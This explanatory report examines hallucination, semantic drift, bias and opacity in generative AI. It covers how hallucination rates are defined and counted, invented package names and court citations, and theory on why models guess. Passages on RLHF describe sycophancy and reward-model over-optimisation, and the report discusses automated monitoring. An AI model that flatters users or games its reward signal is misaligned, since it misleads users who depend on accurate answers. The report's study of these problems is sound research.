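# Hallucination, semantic drift and opacity in generative AI, and the limits of human assessment

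## What generative models are and why their reliability is hard to judge

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Its best-known form is the large language model, which underlies chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that almost a billion people used general-purpose AI for work and learning by early 2026. It also found that these systems still sometimes give false information and can answer identical requests differently. A hospital, court or company that wants to use one therefore needs a way to judge how far to trust it. This is difficult, in large part because of how a model produces text.

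### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few numbered tokens rather than as individual letters.

Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely how likely that token is to come next. Barolo illustrates this with made-up numbers. After the words "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The loop stops at a special end marker or at a length limit.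 The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps. For three tokens:

Pr(x₁, x₂, x₃) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × Pr(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The bar means "given". Every token depends on all the tokens before it, so an early choice of "women" over "participants" can change the rest of the paragraph.

Nothing in this loop checks whether a finished sentence is true. Many current products let the model search the web first, then add the results to the text it continues. This helps, but the model still produces its answer token by token, and a fluent but wrong continuation is always possible.

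The software could always pick the most probable token. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) points out that this gives the lowest chance of error at each step if the probabilities are good estimates. But the resulting text is dull and repetitive, so most systems draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In Barolo's illustration, "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students". That ratio grows to about 7 at a temperature of 0.5 and shrinks to about 1.6 at a temperature of 2. Some current models no longer let outside testers remove the randomness by turning the temperature down. Barolo notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a setting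 for reasoning effort instead.

### Training, and where human ratings come in

The probabilities come from billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, which developers set in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens through the model, mostly from web pages, and have it predict the next token at each position. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 2.5 if that probability was 8%, and about 0.7 if it was 50%. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. Because the penalty depends only on how well the predictions match the training text, it treats a popular falsehood the same way as a true sentence.

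The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

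That further training begins with examples of requests and good answers. Then come human ratings, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because scores on an absolute scale come out inconsistent, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Since ratings cost money, developers next train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. For a request x, a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, its training minimises

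−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. In the last step developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

That formula uses only the difference between two scores and has no term for truth. If raters tend to prefer agreeable or confident answers, the reward model learns to score such answers highly and the language model learns to produce them. Barolo traces sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, to this step. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that developers can optimise it too far. So human judgement, with any faults it has, shapes a model well before anyone evaluates it.

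For mathematics and code, developers now also reward answers that a program can check automatically. Most everyday requests offer no such check.

### Why an open-ended answer is hard to score

Unlike a generative model, a classifier such as a spam filter chooses from a fixed list of labels. A tester can score it by running it on a thousand emails that people have already sorted and counting the matches. The human labels are the ground truth, meaning the answers the tester treats as correct. A second tester using the same filter and emails will normally get the same figure.

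If a hospital asked a language model to summarise its forty-page annual report in one paragraph, many different summaries would be acceptable. One competent editor would lead with waiting times and another with the budget deficit, and neither would be wrong.

The traditional shortcut is to have a person write one reference summary and count how many words the model's version shares with it. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on text generation in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* and found that such word-overlap measures are still widely used. They object that these measures penalise valid answers that are worded differently. Suppose the reference is "Waiting times fell but staffing shortages worsened". The summary "Patients got treatment sooner, though more posts stood empty" means much the same but shares no words with it. "Waiting times rose but staffing shortages worsened"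 shares six of the seven words but gets the main fact backwards.

Newer measures compare meaning instead of vocabulary, so they can handle paraphrases, but they still use one person's summary as the standard. The quality that a score represents is also often unclear. Yang and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand and found that only 21–36% of the mentions of a metric included a statement of what it was supposed to measure.

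A checker could compare each claim with the annual report itself instead of the reference summary. This works fairly well for a forty-page document. It shows whether the report supports each claim, but not whether the summary should have mentioned the deficit. The method also becomes less practical as the source grows. Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly (2024) observed in *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* that comparing two summaries of a very large document collection could be too hard even for human experts.

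The model's output also varies at random. If the hospital sends the same request tomorrow, it will probably get a different paragraph, perhaps with an error that today's version lacked. A score for one paragraph therefore describes only one of the many the model could have produced. To judge the model, the hospital has to score many paragraphs, and each is as hard to score as the first.

### Hallucination, semantic drift, bias and opacity

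Complaints about generative AI tend to combine several problems that require different kinds of evidence. Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, reviewed 28 earlier reviews and research agendas and found that much the same problems recurred: hallucinations, performance drift, bias and poor transparency.

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the given source does not support. For example, the hospital's summary might mention a new maternity wing that does not appear in the annual report. Comparing that one sentence with the report is enough to establish the fault. If the hospital did open a maternity wing, the sentence agrees with the world (factuality) but not with the source the model was given (faithfulness). *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge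 Graph Structures* (Gupta, Haque and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a model processes a text that names the planet Gliese 581g and extracts the unsupported claim that the planet contains water. Nobody can say whether the claim is true, but it is still a hallucination because the text does not support it.

Semantic drift is a gradual loss of accuracy or of the original meaning within a text, a conversation or a chain of rewritings. For example, a hospital's annual report might say that it "may close one ward if funding falls". The first rewriting says that the hospital plans to close a ward because of funding, and the second says that it is closing the ward. Each version looks like an acceptable paraphrase of the one before, so the error becomes noticeable only when someone compares the last version with the original. The reviews also discuss "performance drift", which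 is instead a change in a system's behaviour over weeks or months, for instance because the provider has altered the model or the software around it.

Bias is a systematic difference in output that the task does not justify. If the hospital also used the model to summarise job applications, the summaries might praise men for leadership and equally qualified women for teamwork. Any one of these summaries could be accurate. The pattern appears only across many of them, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time, however carefully, will miss it.

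Opacity is a property of the system, not a fault in its output. If the hospital asks the model why it mentioned the maternity wing, the reply will be more generated text, which may not describe what happened inside the model. Such a system is called a black box because people can observe what goes in and what comes out, but cannot see or understand the workings between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons for this: researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, and developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Disclosure would address only the second. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a few also publish the training data, but even someone who has both cannot simply read off why a particular sentence appeared.

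### The argument for automated monitoring

From problems like these many authors conclude that software should do the checking. Gupta and colleagues, who propose a monitor that compares networks of facts extracted from news articles, state the argument compactly in their abstract. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative models are unreliable: they hallucinate, their output drifts in meaning, and they carry biases.
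2. They operate as black boxes, which complicates transparent and objective evaluation.
3. Evaluation rests mainly on subjective human judgement.
4. Human judgement does not scale.
5. Reliable use therefore requires automated, continuous monitoring.

Few people would dispute the first premise as a general statement, but it includes no failure rate, and how much checking a system needs depends on how often it fails and at which tasks.

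The second point, that the models are opaque, is true of most commercial systems, but its role in the argument is less clear. Doctors can test a drug without knowing how it works, and a tester can likewise score a model's answers without seeing inside it. Gupta and colleagues' own monitor needs no access to a model's workings and does not make them any clearer. Opacity is a reason to test outputs thoroughly, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer software over people as the tester.

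Gupta and colleagues are inconsistent about the third premise. In their opening section, they write that current evaluation typically relies on fixed datasets and automated methods, including model judges, which are language models that score another model's output. In the next section, they write that evaluation relies heavily on subjective human metrics. Counts of published research fit the first description better. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 95% used automatic metrics. The share using model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers longer texts, where automatic metrics work worst and human evaluation still has the highest standing. Its counts imply that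 human evaluation declined there too, from about 55% of such papers in 2023 to about 41% in 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. These figures cover academic research, and companies may evaluate their models differently.

A weaker version of the third premise, that evaluation depends indirectly on human judgement, fits these figures better. People write the reference summaries, people's preferences train the reward models, and agreement with human raters is the reason to trust a model judge. If so, automation does not remove human subjectivity, and that agreement often goes untested. Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used a model judge, only 254 compared its verdicts with human ones.

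Human studies of generative models are small. Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 rated samples per study, and three raters was the most common number. A modest random sample can estimate an error rate even for a system with hundreds of millions of users, but sampling works less well for rare errors and for behaviour that changes faster than anyone can organise a new round of ratings.

The conclusion calls for checking that is both continuous and automated, and the two requirements rest on different evidence. Continuous checking is justified because providers keep updating their systems after release and because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests before release do not reliably predict performance in real use. Automated checking requires evidence, missing from the list, that the automatic measure tracks the errors people care about. The reward model is a discouraging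 precedent, since developers built it to reduce the need for human ratings and got a proxy that training can over-optimize. Gupta and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They treat both fact networks in their monitor as "noisy sensors", either of which can be wrong, and their planned improvements include periodic audits by people.

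## Defining and counting hallucinations

Published hallucination rates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 80%. The rates vary partly because the models differ, and partly because researchers disagree about which sentences count as hallucinations and divide by different totals. Someone who compares two rates without checking the definition and the total behind each can easily pick the worse model.

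### Which sentences count

Suppose that a hospital opened in 1926, but a misprint in its annual report gives the year as 1962. A model that summarises the report might write any of these made-up sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | False? | Unsupported by the report? | Stated as fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The hospital opened in 1926." | No | Yes, contradicts it | Yes |
| "The hospital opened in 1962." | Yes | No | Yes |
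| "It was the first hospital in the county." (true, but not in the report) | No | Yes, adds to it | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but it may have opened in 1952." | Yes | Yes, contradicts it | No |

Testers can check a model's output for factuality (agreement with the world) or faithfulness (agreement with the source). If the source says 1962 but the correct year is 1926, a summary that repeats "1962" fails the factuality check and passes the faithfulness check, while a summary that says "1926" does the reverse. Faithfulness is usually the better standard for summaries, because a model that silently corrects its source will sometimes change what was right. A chatbot that answers from memory has no source, so only factuality applies.

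*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to researchers in text generation, who used it only for unfaithful output. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that the source cannot confirm. In the table, "1926" is intrinsic and the remark about the county is extrinsic. Counting additions can change the result a great deal, since summaries often add harmless background, such as the full name behind an abbreviation. Once language models began to answer questions without a source, many researchers extended the word to false statements in general.

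The guess about 1952 is wrong, but it is worded as uncertain. Kim and colleagues argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, because a confident error gives the reader no reason to check. They looked at papers with "hallucination" in the title from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

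Some researchers prefer to call all hallucinations confabulations. In medicine, a confabulation is a false account that a patient gives to fill a gap in memory, without intending to deceive. Kim and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an error that no rewording of the question corrects. When a model gets a question wrong, a tester asks it again in about ten different wordings that add no hints. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know that it was Noah. If no version produces the right answer but at least one produces an admission of uncertainty, the question goes into a separate category, and the remaining errors are classed as confabulations.

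This distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, since better prompts may fix a semantic illusion, while a confabulation probably requires information that the model lacks. It is less suitable for counting how often users receive false statements, because it labels questions rather than answers. If a model first says "I don't know" and then answers a reworded version correctly, the rule classifies the question as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination, although the model never said anything false. The labels also depend on how many rewordings the tester tries, since extra ones can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

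### AA-Omniscience and its three scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, makes *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that measures factuality and separately scores abstention (declining to answer or saying that one does not know). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience* how they made the original 6,000 questions. Software wrote them from authoritative sources on business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It then revised or discarded ambiguous questions and kept questions that were hard for models from several laboratories. The aim was for only an expert to know the answers. Version 1.1, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original.

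The models answer from memory, without documents or web search, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another language model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model would need to check a reliable source counts as not attempted.

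With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the scores are:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out of the denominator. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, which is not what most people would take the phrase to mean. Here are three invented models on 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

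| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate (share of non-correct responses) | Wrong share of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 33% | 30 |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 10% | 40 |
| Model C | 95 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 4% | 91 |

Model C has the fewest wrong answers because it rarely fails, but it has the worst hallucination rate because, when it does fail, it gives a wrong answer four times out of five instead of abstaining. Out of 100 questions, Model C would answer four wrongly and Model B would answer five wrongly. Model B would also leave half of the questions unanswered, so Model C is better for most purposes.

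Model C's rate also rests on only five questions. If it had abstained on one more of them, the rate would have dropped from 80% to 60%. Single answers matter much less in a real test, which has thousands of questions. Even then, the two models' rates describe behaviour on different sets of questions, because each rate is calculated only from the questions that model failed to answer correctly. Model A's rate covers 40 questions, and presumably many of them are easier than the five Model C failed.

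The net score avoids this by dividing by all the questions, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, Model A scores 60 − 30k and Model B scores 45 − 5k, so Model B is ahead only when k is above 0.6. A guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is greater than k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 9. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about drug doses should probably set k far above 1, and can recalculate the ranking if it has the counts of right and wrong answers.

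On the real test, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The 12-point difference means that it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, and about 9 that are partial or missing. Its hallucination rate is therefore near 57% (12 out of 21), although rounding in the published figures could shift this by several points. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, and is a tiny model with, as its name indicates, about 1.7 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

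Such a small model can do so well because the hallucination rate gives no credit for knowledge. A model that knows very little can keep its rate low by abstaining almost every time. With 5 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 87 abstentions (again invented numbers), the rate would be 8% and the net score −3. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this program would have come fourth among the 36 models in their original test, because only three scored above zero. The best of those, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A net score of 67 a year later, on a harder set of questions, is a very large improvement.

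The original results also include a small model with a comparatively low rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% correctly, with a rate of 81%. These figures work out to about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Haiku and 49 for GPT-5. Haiku therefore made fewer errors, as its lower rate suggests, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly.

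News reports tend to omit what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gave the model's rate as 4.2% "on factual questions", but the figure is a percentage of the responses that were not correct. Voss also places the model among those that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That leaves at most 55 non-correct responses per 100 questions, of which at most two or three are wrong answers. Reading the 4.2% as a share of all questions therefore makes the model look somewhat worse than it is. The same mistake with Claude Fable 5.2 would turn 12 wrong answers per 100 questions into 57.

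### Invented software packages

Programmers install ready-made packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code will sometimes name a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails, but an attacker who has guessed the name can register it first and fill the package with malicious code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Hallucinated package names are also easy to count, because anyone can check whether a registry lists a name.

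Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models. The study first appeared in May 2026, and a corrected version in November replaced all its figures. The last column below is recalculated from Churilov's numbers without refusals (prompts for which the model declined or returned no usable code).

| Model | Prompts refused | Invented names, share of package mentions | Responses with an invented name, share of all prompts | Same, share of prompts not refused |
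|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.14% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest hallucination rate per package mention and the lowest per prompt. It refused 31.51% of the prompts, and these refusals lower its per-prompt rate because they count as prompts but contain no package names. Without them, GPT-5.4-mini ranks in the middle. That comparison is still not quite fair, because the prompts it answered may have been easier or harder than those it refused. Churilov also ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, which may have affected its refusals and errors.

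Which column to use depends on who is asking. A security team that wants to know how many of the package names in its code will be suspicious needs the share of mentions. A programmer who wants to know how often a request will lead to an invented package needs the share of prompts, but also needs the refusals, because a refused request leaves the work undone. Some differences are too small to matter. For example, the per-prompt gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could easily be chance.

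The November correction shows how much the definition of "does not exist" can affect the count. Churilov had originally compared the names with lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. The original count also included many names that were correct in context. In Python, for instance, a program loads the package PyYAML with the line "import yaml", so a checker that looks only for a package called "yaml" may report a fault in working code. For the new version, Churilov looked up each name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and allowed for packages registered after the model named them. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098.

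Churilov reused the questions that Spracklen and colleagues had put to 2024 models, so the two sets of results can be compared. In 2024, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the package names they mentioned, and open-source models 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, now invents names about as often as its commercial competitors. The lowest rate has not improved, at 3.59% in 2024 and 3.63% among the five models Churilov tested. The real trend might be slightly worse, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and newer models may have seen them in training.

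The threat to programmers is hard to express as a rate. Within about six months of the test, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of the packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep the names from attackers.

### Invented citations in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and attached one of the fake decisions to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then imported the full text of the fake decision, with links to other fake cases. The text disappeared after a few days.

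Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the most widely cited list of legal cases involving hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that the list contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The list is therefore good evidence of harm, since courts have had to deal with the invented material and some of the people responsible have paid fines or lost their cases.

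Charlotin's list of cases is not evidence of how often AI invents citations in legal work. For a case to reach the list, a model has to invent something, the person filing has to miss it, and the opponent or the judge has to catch it. The court must then mention it in a decision that Charlotin finds. Nobody knows how many inventions never reach the list, or how many filings people draft with AI, which is the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

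*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page from the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. Clio notes that the 955 are only the cases somebody caught, and that the denominator includes filings in which AI played no part. If, hypothetically, AI had helped with one case in twenty, the rate among those cases would be about one in 2,100, and uncaught hallucinations would raise it further. Any such rate depends almost entirely on the guess about AI use.

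Even the numerator, the number of cases, depends on who compiles it. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October, but these include suspected and disputed cases. Lee also warns that these are research entries, not necessarily separate judgments.

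The recent trend is also hard to interpret. Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models, which may well be right, but lawyers may also have started checking more carefully, or judges may have tired of writing about hallucinations. The daily rate in the fourth quarter is about half that of the third, a drop so steep that some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reported in May that the number of filings with fabricated citations was growing from year to year. This is compatible with the quarterly decline, because the 2026 quarters already add up to 1,390 cases, more than in all earlier years together.

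### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers list all their references, so the share that is hallucinated can be estimated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers by searching for each title in large catalogues of publications. Some titles could not be found even before language models became widespread, because of misprints or gaps in the catalogues, so the researchers subtracted this earlier share from later ones. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, 0.21% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which is mainly for social science and law.

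These figures are shares of all references, including those people found without AI, and they count only the inventions that got past the papers' own authors. They show how far invented references have spread through the literature, but give little evidence of how often any particular model invents them. When researchers asked models for references in experiments between 2023 and 2025, the invented share ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%, varying between models and over time. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many invented references escape later checks, which is impossible for the courts. They traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

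Even when every reference is counted, the hallucination rate can be wrong if the checker misreads the references. In January 2026 Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original software had extracted the citations from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters corrupted many identifiers, and it had recovered no citations from 16 of the papers. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. Of the citations the first audit had flagged, none that İlter could trace was fabricated.

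The new audit's automatic stage was not reliable either. It put only five of the 13 fabrications into the categories meant for suspicious references. The other eight resembled real titles closely enough to pass as partial matches. Most of the fabrications mixed parts of real publications with false details, and two had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. İlter had to read the doubtful entries, with help from an AI assistant, to find the fabrications.

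### Checklist for a hallucination rate

Before relying on a published rate, a reader should be able to answer four questions:

1. What did the testers count as a hallucination? They may have counted false statements, unsupported ones or both, and hedged guesses may or may not be among them. A few scored examples, like the coal coke answers, are more informative than a general definition. It also helps to know how the testers confirmed that something did not exist.

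2. What is the rate a share of? Common choices are all questions, the answers given, the responses that were not correct, and single items such as package names or references. If the source also gives the raw counts, a reader can work out whichever share fits the intended use.

3. What happened to abstentions? They can lower a rate by enlarging the denominator, or vanish from it altogether. The abstention rate should stand next to the hallucination rate, along with any instruction that encouraged the model to abstain. Without such an instruction, the same model may guess more often.

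4. Could the model search the web or consult documents? A rate from memory alone, as in AA-Omniscience, may be a poor guide to a product that looks things up. Search does not remove the problem, however. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The model also has to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that expands it to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

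## Explaining hallucinations and detecting them in single answers

A hallucination rate describes thousands of answers, but a doctor or lawyer who uses a model usually has one answer and needs to know whether to believe it. Researchers have built several kinds of detector, and how well each one works depends on what caused the error. If the model made up a date, it will probably give a different one when asked again, but it will probably repeat a mistake it learned from its training text.

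### Why base models make false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, and with the idea that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a quiz about birthdays in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. A tester uses the base model to sort them. The tester looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement and accepts it as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

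err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, err_quiz is the share of quiz statements that the tester sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. It is the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

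To prove this, suppose the tester wrongly accepts a share x of the false statements. These x|E| statements each have a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least x. Suppose the tester also wrongly rejects a share y of the true training text. The model then puts at least y − δ of its probability on statements below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that can be on true statements, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is on false statements. Adding the two amounts shows that the model generates a false statement with a probability of at least x + y − |V|/|E| − δ. The two halves of the quiz count equally, so x + y is twice the quiz error.

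For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the tester sorted, say, 10% of the quiz wrongly, about 20% minus δ of the birthdays the model generates would be false. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model put too little probability above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up would lower the training penalty. The errors therefore come from fitting the training text well, and they would appear even if that text contained no mistakes.

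Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them, so it can get them only from text that states them. To estimate how many such facts the training text lacks, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next example is new roughly equals the share of examples so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% is an estimate of the share of birthdays missing from the text, so the errors need not fall on the birthdays that appeared once.

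The exact theorem is weaker than this rule of thumb. It subtracts δ, 2/|E| and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the share of facts seen once, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum rises to about 18%.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which this result builds, has no notion of truth. It treats whatever the source of the documents contains as fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper does separate valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. According to that paper, real training text should push error rates higher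 because it is full of mistakes. The floor also applies only to base models, so we can infer little from it about a finished product that can search the web or abstain.

A model may also hallucinate, even when it isn't missing facts, because it repeats a popular misconception from its training text or is poorly suited to the task. For example, in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found one.

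### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers can train a base model to answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the most popular tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

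Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would lower the break-even point to 67%.)

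| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score if a wrong answer loses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The net score in AA-Omniscience already deducts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that mainstream tests should do the same and state the confidence threshold for answering. If the threshold is hidden, a harsh penalty favors models that abstain often, while a mild one favors models that answer more. If the question states the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

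*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t. At a threshold t of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. According to the paper, the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right.

Some evidence suggests that models have a usable estimate of how likely they are to be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, abstained more often as the probability behind its answer fell, even when the instructions gave no threshold. It abstained about half the time when its confidence, rescaled to match its accuracy, was near 77%. Getting a model to follow whatever threshold the user sets has been harder. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*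 (2026), one team that varied the threshold during training blamed its failure on the noise this caused, and another argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty for wrong answers at once.

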